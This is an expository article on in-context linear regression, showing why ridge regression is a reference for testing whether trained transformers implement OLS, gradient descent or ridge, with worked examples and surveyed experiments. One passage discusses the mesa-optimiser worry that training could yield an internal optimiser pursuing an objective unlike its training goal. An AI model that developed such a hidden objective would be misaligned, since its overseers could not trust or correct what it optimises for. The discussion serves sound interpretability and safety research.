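# Ridge regression as a benchmark for testing whether neural networks implement known statistical algorithms

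## In-context regression and what it means to implement an algorithm

Ridge regression, introduced in 1970, is a statistical method for fitting a linear relationship between inputs and a numerical label. It fits weights by keeping both the errors on the data and the weights small, and a single formula gives the result. Since about 2022, machine learning researchers have also used it to test whether a neural network carries out a known statistical algorithm or does something else that happens to produce similar numbers. They train the network on many small regression problems, give it a new one, and compare its prediction with the formula's.

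These experiments study in-context learning, in which a network predicts a new label from examples in its input while its own weights stay fixed. The term comes from work on large language models. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, illustrate it with translation: after the text "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a language model produces "dog", though nobody has retrained it for the purpose. In the numerical version, vectors and numbers take the place of words:

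(1, 0) → 2,  (1, 1) → 1,  (3, 2) → ?

Each of these labels is twice the first coordinate minus the second, so the missing label is 4. This rule is usually written as a hidden task vector, here w = (2, −1), and each label is the dot product y = w·x. Some experiments add random noise to the labels. The whole input, example pairs followed by a query x, is called a prompt.

### The training objective

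To build one training prompt, Garg and colleagues draw a task vector at random, draw a set of random inputs, and compute the labels. The network M then has to predict every label in the prompt from the pairs that come before it. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimise the average squared error over all these predictions,

(1/(k+1)) · Σ ( M(x₁, y₁, …, xᵢ, yᵢ, xᵢ₊₁) − yᵢ₊₁ )², summed over i = 0, …, k,

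averaged again over random prompts. For the small prompt above, this means one prediction for (1, 0) with no examples to go on, one for (1, 1) after a single example, and one for (3, 2) after two. A single example does not settle the rule: (1, 0) → 2 fixes the first weight and leaves the second open. So the objective rewards good guesses from incomplete information as well as exact recovery of w.

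Every prompt has a new task vector, so memorised answers are of little use. Garg and colleagues tested this with a network trained on 32 million task vectors. Even an ideal lookup of the best match among them would leave an error of around 0.2 on a new prompt, but the network's error was below 0.001 once the prompt contained twice as many examples as input dimensions. The network must therefore work out something about w from the prompt itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) says that the weights hold a general procedure acquired in training, while the network's temporary internal states hold what it has extracted from the current prompt.

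### The transformer

Most of this work uses the transformer, the architecture behind large language models. A transformer holds one vector for each item, or token, of its input. In a regression prompt, each x and each y is a token. Because y is a single number, Garg and colleagues pad it with zeros to the length of x. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, twelve in their network. Each layer computes an update for every vector and adds it to that vector. The running sum at each position, which later layers can use and add to, is called the residual stream.

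Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. At each position t the layer multiplies the current vector by learned matrices to get a query qₜ (unrelated to the query x at the end of the prompt), a key kₜ and a value vₜ. The output at position t is a weighted sum of values,

Σ aₜⱼ vⱼ over positions j ≤ t, with aₜⱼ proportional to exp(qₜ·kⱼ / √dₖ),

where dₖ is the length of the keys and the weights aₜⱼ add up to one. The rescaling that makes them do so is the softmax. Position t therefore reads mostly from the tokens whose keys match its query. The sum stops at t, and for that reason one pass through the network can yield a prediction for every label in the prompt without any label leaking into its own prediction.

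After attention, a small feed-forward network transforms each position's vector separately. Layers also normalise each vector by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. This keeps the numbers in a workable range and lets the network divide. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) points out that an earlier theoretical construction of ridge regression inside a transformer uses normalisation to perform division.

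### Least squares and gradient descent

Write the example inputs as the rows of a matrix X and their labels as a vector y. Ordinary least squares (OLS) chooses the weights that minimise the squared error on the examples, Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)². If the examples determine those weights uniquely, the solution is

ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

In the small prompt, XᵀX has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), Xᵀy is (3, 1), and the formula returns the true task vector, (2, −1). With fewer examples than dimensions, XᵀX has no inverse and many weight vectors fit the examples perfectly, so OLS then means the one with the smallest norm. Given only the example (1, 0) → 2, OLS returns (2, 0), which predicts 2 for the input (1, 1), where the true label is 1. Ridge regression adds a multiple of the identity matrix, λI, to XᵀX before inverting it.

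Gradient descent gets to a solution by repeated small steps against the slope of the error. For n examples and half the mean squared error, one step is

w ← w − (η/n) Xᵀ(Xw − y),

where η sets the step size. Starting from w = 0 with η = 1, the small prompt gives the weights (1.5, 0.5), then (1.25, 0), (1.5, −0.125) and (1.56, −0.31). The corresponding predictions for the query (3, 2) are 5.5, 3.75, 4.25 and 4.06. Given enough steps the weights approach (2, −1), the OLS answer. When many weight vectors fit, gradient descent from zero approaches the smallest one, again like OLS, because every step only adds multiples of the example inputs.

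At the fourth step, the prediction is within 2% of the right answer, but the weights are still far off. For the query (1, −1), they would give 1.88 instead of 3, so a close prediction on one query is weak evidence that the weights are right.

Starting from w = 0, the first step of gradient descent gives w = (η/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for a query x is (η/n) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x). This is a sum of the labels, each weighted by the dot product of its input with the query. Attention without the softmax, called linear attention, computes a sum of the same kind. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) made this resemblance exact by giving explicit weights with which one linear attention layer performs one step of gradient descent. The researchers then trained single linear attention layers on regression prompts. The trained layers had the same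 loss as the gradient step, and their weights matched the construction up to rescalings that cancel out.

### Three meanings of "implement"

In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) stated the hypothesis behind much of this research, that an in-context learner encodes a small model in its internal states and trains it on the examples as it processes them. They proved that a transformer can carry out a step of gradient descent and, with a wider internal state, a one-example update of ridge regression. The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training may never reach them, a doubt that von Oswald and colleagues raised about this construction in particular.

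Saying that a trained network implements algorithm A can mean that it produces A's outputs, that it also computes A's intermediate quantities, or that it carries out A's steps on any valid input, including inputs unlike its training data. Each claim is stronger than the one before, and evidence for a weaker claim is often used to support a stronger one.

Agreement in outputs is the easiest kind to measure, but it doesn't establish which procedure a network uses. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two procedures found in small networks trained to add whole numbers modulo 59, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock face. Both procedures represent the two numbers as points on a circle. The "Clock" procedure adds their angles, while the "Pizza" procedure averages the points and works out which slice of the circle the midpoint falls in. The two can return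 the same sum, but they differ in the scores the network gives to its answers. When the researchers examined one circle at a time in a network without learned attention, a formula derived from Pizza explained about 99% of the variance in those scores, and a formula derived from Clock explained about 75%. Finer measurements of the output can therefore sometimes distinguish procedures that the final answers do not.

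Researchers disagree about whether Clock and Pizza are two different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both are versions of a single abstract algorithm. The same ambiguity arises in regression. A program that inverts XᵀX in one go and a program that updates the inverse example by example both compute the closed-form solution, but whether they count as the same algorithm depends on the level of description. A claim that a network implements a particular algorithm therefore needs to specify that level.

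The claim about intermediate quantities specifies one such level. OLS computes XᵀX, Xᵀy and ŵ, while gradient descent computes a series of provisional weight vectors. A researcher can look for these in the network's internal states with a probe, a small model trained to read off a chosen quantity. But a probe may find information that the network doesn't use to produce its answer. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) sets out three conditions for an internal state to represent something: it carries the information, the system uses that information for the task, and the state can be wrong. A researcher can test the second condition by changing the state. Suppose an internal state encodes ŵ = (2, −1) for the small prompt. If the network uses that state, replacing it with the state from another prompt whose examples imply (0, 1) should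 change the prediction for (3, 2) from 4 to 2.

*Parasite Features* (2026) describes the general form of such a test. The researcher writes the algorithm as a graph with input, inner and output nodes, then checks whether the network and the graph are equivalent as causal models. The result depends heavily on how freely the researcher may translate between the two. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the translation is unrestricted. In their experiments on a language task, their translations passed every intervention test even on language models with random, untrained weights. Most researchers allow only linear translations, which avoids this result but assumes that networks store information linearly. That assumption matters for regression because Akyürek and colleagues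 report preliminary evidence that the late layers of their networks encode the weight vector non-linearly.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) used both kinds of evidence in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They trained small transformers on sequences from random Markov chains, in which each state depends only on the one before. They first compared the networks' outputs with four optimal predictors, each built on different assumptions. Then they cut the connections inside the network one at a time, replacing the signal on each with its average, to see which ones the prediction relied on. They found that different output patterns went with different circuits, but also showed that transformers can in principle reach the same optimal predictions on new chains by two separate mechanisms, so the outputs alone would not have shown which mechanism a network used.

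The requirement that the steps work on any valid input is much harder to meet. The OLS formula isn't fitted to a training distribution, so it works for labels of any size, and if every label doubles, so does the prediction. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reports that a 12-layer transformer trained on least-squares problems was more brittle than gradient descent when the labels came from an unfamiliar distribution. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites similar failures as evidence that such networks don't run OLS. These failures count against the strongest reading, but the two weaker readings could still hold, because a network could compute something close to OLS within the range of its training data and lose accuracy outside it. The single linear layer of von Oswald and colleagues is a rare case in which all three readings hold,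 at least for one gradient step, because the weights themselves match.

### Why regression, and why it matters

Linear regression makes this testable because we can write down both the ideal prediction and the quantities a correct method would compute along the way. Nobody can do that for a task like "chien → dog". Zhao notes that the natural solutions to linear regression are well understood: least squares for clean data, ridge regression under Gaussian assumptions, and gradient descent when computation is limited. Each implies specific values, both in the output and inside the network, that researchers can look for.

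Part of the interest comes from AI safety. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what happens if training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, which they call a mesa-optimiser. They define an optimiser as a system that searches among candidates, such as plans or outputs, for ones that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. They worried that such optimisation might arise unintentionally, and that its objective might differ from the one used in training. They also argued that input-output behaviour cannot determine whether something is an optimiser, since a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very well without searching for anything.

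Von Oswald and colleagues describe their trained transformers as mesa-optimisers because the networks fit a model by gradient descent as they process a prompt. Whether the networks meet the 2019 definition is debatable. Their layer takes gradient steps on squared error because its weights fix that one calculation, and it has no separate objective that someone could replace. Fitting a line to a few points also doesn't involve any goal in the outside world. The result is better evidence that training can produce an iterative optimisation procedure than that it produces the kind of optimiser Hubinger and colleagues worried about. Even the claim about an iterative procedure depends on what the network computes internally. Gradient descent, run for long enough, gives the same predictions as the closed-form OLS solution, but only gradient descent improves a candidate solution step by step.

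## Ridge regression and why its answer is a suitable reference

*Ridge Regression* (Hoerl and Kennard, 1970) introduced ridge regression to correct a fault in ordinary least squares (OLS). On scientific and engineering data whose input variables are correlated, OLS often gives weights that are far too large, some with the wrong sign.

The eigenvectors of XᵀX are perpendicular directions in the input space, and each eigenvalue sᵢ is the sum of the squared components of the examples along its direction. If the labels contain noise of variance σ², the expected squared distance between the OLS weights and the true ones is σ² Σ 1/sᵢ. A single direction along which the inputs have only small components can therefore make this error large.

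### From the penalty to the formula

Hoerl and Kennard's answer was to prefer short weight vectors: among all vectors with the same squared error on the examples, their method takes the shortest. Textbooks usually reach the same estimator by adding a penalty to the squared error, so that the weights minimise

|y − Xw|² + λ|w|².

Multiplied out, this is yᵀy − 2wᵀXᵀy + wᵀXᵀXw + λwᵀw. Its gradient with respect to w is 2(XᵀX + λI)w − 2Xᵀy, and setting the gradient to zero gives

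(XᵀX + λI)w = Xᵀy, so ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

The matrix XᵀX + λI is invertible whenever λ is positive, even if there are fewer examples than dimensions. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) proves this by showing that wᵀ(XᵀX + λI)w equals |Xw|² + λ|w|², which is positive for every nonzero w. The same fact makes ŵ the only minimizer.

For a prompt with one example, (2, 1) → 5, and the query (1, 1), the minimum-norm OLS solution is (2, 1), which predicts 3. For ridge regression with λ = 1, the matrix XᵀX + λI has rows (5, 2) and (2, 2), and Xᵀy is (10, 5). The solution is (5/3, 5/6), which predicts 2.5. These weights have a smaller norm than the OLS weights, but they no longer fit the example exactly, predicting about 4.17 instead of 5.

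*Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) describes another way to get the same result, which is to run OLS after adding one artificial example per dimension, each of length √λ along its own axis and with the label 0. Here the added examples are (1, 0) → 0 and (0, 1) → 0, and OLS on the three examples returns (5/3, 5/6). The penalty has the same effect as adding a little data generated with every weight equal to zero.

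### Shrinkage along each direction

Along each eigenvector of XᵀX, the ridge weights are the OLS weights multiplied by

s / (s + λ).

The single example above has s = 5 along its own direction, so with λ = 1 the factor is 5/6 and the prediction falls from 3 to 2.5. In general, the prediction for this prompt is 15/(5 + λ), which is 1.5 at λ = 5 and 0.5 at λ = 25.

As λ approaches zero, the factor approaches 1 in every direction the examples cover. In any other direction, s is zero and the ridge weights have no component for any positive λ. The ridge weights therefore approach the minimum-norm OLS solution, which fits the examples as well as possible and has no component in the uncovered directions.

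Ridge and OLS weights differ only in length when there is a single example or when all the eigenvalues are equal. If the eigenvalues all equal 1, ridge divides the OLS weights by 1 + λ, as *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) shows. To tell ridge from a cruder rule that shrinks all the OLS weights by the same proportion, a researcher needs prompts with unequal eigenvalues.

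Suppose that the true task vector is (1, 1) and the inputs are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), which are almost parallel. The correct labels are 1 and 1.1, but noise raises the second to 1.2. OLS fits both labels exactly with the weights (1, 2), so an error of 0.1 in one label has doubled the second weight. If the rows of X are the inputs, the eigenvalues of XᵀX are about 2 and 0.005. With λ = 0.01, ridge keeps 99.5% of the OLS solution along the first eigenvector and a third of it along the second. This gives weights of roughly (1.06, 0.70), which are not a multiple of the OLS weights. For the query (0, 1), OLS predicts 2 and ridge predicts 0.70, while the true answer is 1.

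Hastie found a similar pattern in a simulation with 100 examples and 54 inputs. The OLS weights were erratic, and the ridge weights were much closer to the true ones. The James–Stein rule, which shrinks all the OLS weights by the same factor, did not do well on the same data.

### The Bayesian reading

So far λ is a free choice. It acquires a correct value once there is a probability distribution over task vectors. Suppose that each prompt's w comes from an isotropic Gaussian with variance τ² in every direction, written w ~ N(0, τ²I), and that each label equals w·x plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the probability of a particular w given the examples is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the observed labels under it. The negative logarithm of that product, apart from terms without w, is

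|y − Xw|² / 2σ² + |w|² / 2τ².

Multiplying by 2σ² gives |y − Xw|² + (σ²/τ²)|w|², the ridge objective with λ = σ²/τ². The ridge weights are therefore the most probable weights given the examples. Because the objective is quadratic in w, the posterior distribution of w given the examples is Gaussian. A Gaussian's peak is also its mean, so the ridge weights are the posterior mean. The posterior covariance is σ²(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹.

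Hoerl and Kennard mentioned this interpretation in 1970. They added that anyone who disliked treating the true weights as random could instead regard ridge as least squares under a constraint. In-context experiments avoid this dispute because the researchers draw the true weights w at random.

Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s, w contributes variance sτ² to the labels and the noise contributes σ². Substituting λ = σ²/τ² turns the shrinkage factor s/(s + λ) into sτ²/(sτ² + σ²), the share of the total variance that is signal. *Mathematics of Data Science* identifies this as the Wiener filter, the rule engineers use to recover a signal from a noisy measurement with the least expected squared error. In the example with two almost parallel inputs, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a prior variance of 1 give λ = 0.01. The expected squared error along the weak direction is then about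 2 for OLS, 1 for always guessing zero, and 0.67 for ridge.

The ridge prediction depends on σ² and τ² only through their ratio. If both double, the prediction stays the same, although the predictive variance doubles. A network's point predictions can therefore show which ratio it has adapted to, but not the two variances separately.

### Why a fully trained network must agree

Training on squared error rewards the mean of the posterior. Call the examples D and let c be any prediction for the query x. Then

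E[(y − c)² | x, D] = Var(y | x, D) + (c − E[y | x, D])².

No predictor can reduce the first term, which is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the examples. The second term is zero only when c is the conditional mean, which is the ridge prediction under the Gaussian assumptions. Akyürek and colleagues use this argument to identify ridge regression as the Bayes-optimal predictor for their noisy prompts. Noise in the query's label doesn't change the optimal prediction, because it averages to zero and the examples give no information about it.

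For the prompt (2, 1) → 5 with σ² = τ² = 1, the posterior for w·x at the query (1, 1) has mean 2.5 and variance 0.5. Ridge regression predicts the mean, so its expected squared error against the noiseless label is 0.5. OLS predicts 3, which is 0.5 away from the mean, and this adds 0.5² = 0.25 to give an expected squared error of 0.75.

Averaging the identity over all training prompts shows that the network's loss equals the loss of ridge regression plus the mean squared difference between their predictions. To reach the minimum loss, the network must match ridge regression on all prompts except a set with probability zero. This holds at every position in the prompt, since the training objective covers them all. Before any examples, the right prediction is 0. After that, it is the ridge prediction, with the same λ throughout if the ridge objective sums the squared errors. If the objective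 averages them over n examples, the matching penalty is λ/n.

A similar argument applies to networks that output a full probability distribution. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) trains such networks on datasets drawn from a chosen prior and shows that the training loss equals the average divergence between the network's distribution and the true Bayesian one, plus a constant.

Neither version guarantees that training reaches the minimum. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) notes that the optimum in its proof depends only on the task distribution, and that the theorem does not establish whether a given architecture can represent or learn it. For squared error, though, the identity also applies to networks that don't reach the minimum. If a network's loss is 0.01 above the minimum, its predictions differ from ridge's by 0.1 in root mean square. This figure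 is an average over the training distribution, so the difference may be larger on rare prompts, and the figure does not apply to prompts from outside that distribution.

The optimum does not depend on the architecture, so ridge can serve as the reference for very different networks. *Dendritic In-Context Learning in a Single-Layer Spiking Neural Network* (2026) studies a network modelled on biological neurons and uses ridge with λ = σ² as the ceiling on its accuracy. The network falls about 17% short of that ceiling on problems with 10 to 40 dimensions. However, any network trained close to the optimum has to agree with ridge on ordinary prompts, whatever it computes internally, so agreement there is mostly evidence that training succeeded.

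### The dual form

The ridge formula inverts a matrix with one row and column per input dimension. An equivalent formula uses one row and column per example. Both (XᵀX + λI)Xᵀ and Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI) multiply out to XᵀXXᵀ + λXᵀ, so they are equal, and moving the two bracketed matrices to opposite sides gives

(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

The matrix XXᵀ contains the dot products between pairs of example inputs. Hastie derives the dual form from the observation that the ridge weights are always a combination of those inputs, ŵ = Σ αᵢxᵢ, with coefficients α = (XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y. The prediction is then

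Σ αᵢ (xᵢ·x).

For the prompt (2, 1) → 5, the matrix XXᵀ is the single number 5. With λ = 1, α is 5/6. The dot product of (2, 1) with the query is 3, so the prediction is again 5/6 × 3 = 2.5. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, this method takes less computation because the matrix to invert is smaller.

The first step of gradient descent has the same form, but with a constant times the raw label yᵢ in place of αᵢ. Ridge's coefficients also account for how the examples overlap. When λ is very large, this overlap has little effect, α is close to y/λ, and ridge gives nearly the same predictions as one gradient step. An experiment meant to distinguish ridge from one gradient step therefore needs a moderate λ.

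Having two exact formulas also makes ridge regression harder to find inside a network. The first formula computes a weight vector ŵ, while the second, the dual, can compute a prediction from dot products without forming ŵ. If a probe fails to find ŵ in the internal states, the network may still be computing ridge regression with the dual formula.

### What makes ridge a good reference

In ordinary data analysis, nobody knows the best λ for ridge. Hoerl and Kennard proved that some positive λ always gives a lower expected squared error in the weights than OLS does, but the range of values their proof covers depends on the true weights. Analysts therefore usually choose λ by cross-validation, fitting the model on part of the data and comparing candidate values by their error on the rest.

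In an in-context experiment, the researcher sets σ² and τ², and so knows the optimal λ before training starts. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026), for example, uses 8-dimensional tasks with unit prior variance and a noise variance of 0.25, so the reference is ridge with λ = 0.25. The researcher doesn't have to tune λ, and every prompt has a single correct number to compare with the network's output.

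The parameter λ also allows a more demanding test than a single comparison. If the researcher changes the noise and trains a new network, the predictions should shift by a calculable amount, which a general tendency to predict small numbers would not produce. Akyürek and colleagues ran this test, and the λ that best described their networks rose with the noise, as the theory requires. *Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used two tasks with noise levels of 0.1 and 0.5. If the prior variance is the same, the optimal values of λ differ by a factor of 25, the ratio of the noise variances. No ridge predictor with a fixed λ was best on both tasks, and networks trained on only one noise level did worse than the optimum on the other.

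Ridge and OLS differ most when data are scarce or noisy. With λ = 0.25, ridge keeps 80% of the OLS solution in a direction with eigenvalue 1, but 99.5% in a direction with eigenvalue 50. Eigenvalues grow as examples accumulate, so the two methods give nearly the same answer on long prompts. The difference is largest when the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions, where XᵀX tends to have an eigenvalue near zero. In the noisy 20-dimensional problems of Garg and colleagues, the OLS error rises to a peak at around 20 examples and then falls. Ridge with the optimal λ has no such peak, because its expected error along each direction, σ²/(s + λ), never exceeds τ² and never rises as examples are added.

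The computation is also hard enough to make the result interesting. Zhao notes that the ridge prediction is linear in the query but nonlinear in the prompt as a whole, because the matrix inverse depends on all the example inputs. The network therefore has to compute or approximate a new inverse for every prompt.

If the prompt contains (2, 1) → 5 twice instead of once, s rises from 5 to 10 and the ridge prediction with λ = 1 rises from 2.5 to 2.73. A sum of labels weighted by similarity to the query would double, and an average of the same terms would not change. To get 2.73, the network has to give each copy less weight because the other is present. Even in one dimension, where the prediction is x Σxᵢyᵢ / (Σxᵢ² + λ), the network has to divide by a quantity that it can only compute from the prompt.

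### Methods without a general formula

Few regression methods have all of these properties. The lasso, for example, replaces the penalty λ|w|² with λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which tends to set some weights exactly to zero. *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) explains that the lasso has no general closed form because the natural formula contains the signs of the weights, which depend on the solution.

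For the prompt (2, 1) → 5 with λ = 1, we can still find the lasso answer easily by hand by guessing that the first weight is positive and the second is zero, solving for the first, and checking that the guess is consistent. This gives weights of (2.375, 0). But each weight can be positive, negative or zero, so a 20-dimensional problem has about 3.5 billion possible patterns. Practical algorithms approach the answer iteratively instead of trying every pattern, for example by adjusting one weight at a time.

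The lasso also lacks ridge's link to the training loss. Lasso weights are the most probable weights given the data and a Laplace prior. The resulting posterior is not Gaussian, so its peak and mean generally differ, and a network trained on squared error should approach the mean. Even if the true weights were drawn from a Laplace prior, a perfectly trained network would not reproduce the lasso.

Garg and colleagues compared a transformer with the lasso on 20-dimensional tasks in which only three weights were nonzero. On a scale where always predicting zero scores 1, the transformer's error was 0.58 after five examples and the lasso's was 0.62. After ten examples, the transformer's error was 0.09 and the lasso's was 0.08. The lasso is a useful benchmark on this task, but its error is not the lowest possible.

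Regression with a neural network is even further from having a formula. Garg and colleagues also trained a transformer on prompts whose labels came from random two-layer networks with 100 hidden units. For comparison, they had to train a new two-layer network on each prompt's examples, using Adam, a variant of gradient descent. That network's predictions can depend on its random starting weights, the step size and the number of steps, so the transformer has no single prediction to match. After 100 examples, both methods had an error of 0.17, but equal average errors do not show that they made the same predictions. Without a formula for the optimum, it is also unclear how much of that error a better method could remove.

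## The isotropic Gaussian experiments and what isotropy fixes

Most comparisons between trained networks and linear regression formulas follow a design that Garg and colleagues set out in 2022. They drew the inputs x, the query and the task vector w independently from an isotropic Gaussian with variance 1 in each of 20 dimensions. Each label was w·x without noise, a sum of 20 products with variance 1, so the labels had variance 20. They divided squared errors by 20, so a predictor that always answers 0 scores 1.

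### Training and results

The network has the architecture of GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, but the researchers trained it from scratch without text. It has 9.5 million parameters and 12 layers, each with 8 attention heads, which are separate attention operations running in parallel. A learned linear map turns each padded x or y into a vector of length 256, and another turns the network's output into a single number. Training took 500,000 steps, with 64 new prompts in each.

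Training began with easier prompts, which had 11 examples each and inputs with only 5 nonzero coordinates. Every 2,000 steps the researchers added one coordinate and two examples, so the prompts reached 20 dimensions and 41 examples after 30,000 steps. This curriculum mainly speeds up training. Networks trained without it in 20 dimensions ended up about as accurate, but in 50 dimensions their loss barely changed in 500,000 steps.

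Without noise, the optimal λ is zero, so the right reference is minimum-norm OLS. The network's error was close to that of OLS at every prompt length. It was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40, where OLS makes no error. The network typically missed the correct label by 14% of a label's standard deviation with 20 examples and by 2.4% with 40. Prompts with exactly 20 examples are especially hard because the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX is then usually below 0.1, while the largest is near 80.

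One of the simpler baselines estimates w by averaging yᵢxᵢ over the examples, which equals one gradient step from zero with η = 1. On these prompts, its expected error is (d + 1)/n for n examples in d dimensions. With 40 examples, that is 0.53, nearly 900 times the network's error.

Garg and colleagues also looked at the weights that the network's predictions imply. If a prediction is linear in the query, its gradient with respect to the query is the estimated weight vector. With fewer than 20 examples, OLS recovers only the projection of w onto the span of the inputs. Over 1,280 prompts, the network's gradient pointed almost exactly along that projection, whatever the number of examples. But they scaled both vectors to the same length, so this test would not detect weights that were uniformly too small.

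The result held with limited training data. Networks trained on only 1 million distinct prompts, or on prompts built from only 10,000 distinct task vectors, had errors close to that of the original network. Larger networks were more accurate, and higher-dimensional problems were harder.

### Later versions of the experiment

Later researchers kept the random regression prompts and changed most other design choices. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, reduced the network to a single attention layer. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, removed the softmax and varied the number of layers. *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression* (2026) reports on 12-layer networks trained for 500,000 steps with batches of 64, as in the original design,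 but with labels from random smooth functions. Its benchmark is kernel ridge regression, which replaces the dot products in ridge's dual formula with another measure of similarity.

| Study | Dimensions | Noise variance | Optimal λ | Prompt | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | 20 | 0 | 0 | up to 40 examples | 12-layer transformer |
| *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* | 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 6 examples | transformer that outputs probabilities for 41 label intervals |
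| *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* | 8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | context length 128 | transformer that outputs a distribution |
| He and colleagues | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 40 examples | one softmax attention layer |
| Bordelon and colleagues | 32 | 0 | 0 | varied | linear attention, varied depth |
| *Dendritic In-Context Learning in a Single-Layer Spiking Neural Network* | 10–40 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2 examples per dimension | one-layer spiking network |
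| *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression* | 5 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 40 examples | 12-layer transformer |

In He and colleagues' experiments, the optimal λ is larger than the noise variance because the task vectors have variance 1/5 in each direction instead of 1. Large transformers stay close to the optimum when the labels are noisy. In the spiking-network study, an ordinary transformer came within about 1% of ridge regression in 25 dimensions.

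### What rotational symmetry makes simple

Suppose we rotate every input, the query and the task vector of a prompt in the same way. The dot products stay the same, and so do the labels. Under isotropic Gaussians, the rotated prompt is also as probable as the original, so the ideal prediction cannot change. For example, a quarter turn changes the prompt (2, 1) → 5 with query (1, 1) into (−1, 2) → 5 with query (−1, 1). With λ = 1, ridge predicts 2.5 for both.

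The symmetry also removes most of the unknowns from calculations. If no rotation changes the average of a symmetric matrix over all prompts, that average must be a multiple of the identity, because the effect of any other symmetric matrix would differ between directions. For example, the average of XᵀX is nI. The ridge penalty needs only one number, λ, for the same reason. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that λI would become a full matrix if the task vector's variance differed between directions.

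Without noise, the expected squared prediction error of OLS with n examples in d dimensions is d − n when n < d. The OLS weights miss the part of w outside the span of the inputs, which covers d − n dimensions, and each missing dimension adds 1 to the expected squared length of the error in w. The query has variance 1 in every direction, so the expected squared error of the prediction equals this length. For 10 examples in 20 dimensions it is 10, or 0.5 on the scale of Garg and colleagues. No predictor can do better, since the examples contain no information about the missing part of w.

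With noise of variance σ² and n > d + 1 examples, the average OLS error is σ²d/(n − d − 1). In 20 dimensions with σ² = 1, it is about 1.05 at 40 examples, 2.2 at 30, and infinite at 21. This is why the OLS error peaks on noisy prompts.

### Where ridge and one gradient step agree

Isotropic inputs can also make different methods look alike. If XᵀX were exactly nI, the ridge weights would be Xᵀy/(n + λ), and one gradient step from zero with η = n/(n + λ) would give the same weights.

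Long isotropic prompts approach this situation. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) describes the general case, where, given enough examples, the one-step prediction differs from the Bayes-optimal one only by the inverse of the input covariance. For isotropic inputs with variance 1, that inverse is the identity, so the difference disappears.

The prompts in most experiments are far too short for XᵀX/n to be close to the identity. When n and d are large, the eigenvalues of XᵀX/n fill the range from (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))², a standard result about random matrices. With n = 40 and d = 20, this range is about 0.09 to 2.9, so the largest eigenvalue is about 34 times the smallest. For the same d, getting every eigenvalue within 10% of 1 would require about 8,400 examples.

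The spread strongly affects a single gradient step. Without noise, the most accurate step gives the weights Xᵀy/(n + d + 1), where n + d + 1 is 61 here. This step recovers 6% of the task vector along the weakest direction and 191% along the strongest, which is an overshoot. Ridge with λ = 1 recovers 77% and 99% along the same two directions.

The expected squared error of this best step is d(d + 1)/(n + d + 1). In 20 dimensions it compares with OLS as follows:

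| Examples | Best single gradient step | OLS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.1 | 19 |
| 10 | 13.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10.2 | 0 |
| 40 | 6.9 | 0 |

Ridge and one gradient step perform almost equally well with one example, because both can only return a multiple of that example's input. Their performance becomes similar again on very long prompts. An experiment that compares them should therefore use prompts of intermediate length, such as one or two examples per dimension. He and colleagues used 40 examples in 5 dimensions, which is less suitable because the eigenvalues of XᵀX/n then range only from about 0.4 to 1.8.

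### The best single attention layer

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved what happens when a network is too small to compute ridge regression. They studied one layer of linear attention with isotropic inputs and task vectors and noisy labels. Getting closer to the ridge weights still lowers the training loss, but the layer can only form sums of products of the inputs and labels, so it cannot invert XᵀX + λI and can only approximate those weights.

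The answer follows from two symmetries. If we flip the sign of every label, the new prompt is as probable as the old one, and the ridge weights change sign too. Any part of the weights the layer predicts with that doesn't change sign can therefore only add error. The part that remains is a fixed matrix times Xᵀy. By rotational symmetry, the best such matrix is a multiple of the identity. The optimal layer therefore predicts with the weights ηXᵀy, which is one step of gradient descent with the factor 1/n included in η.

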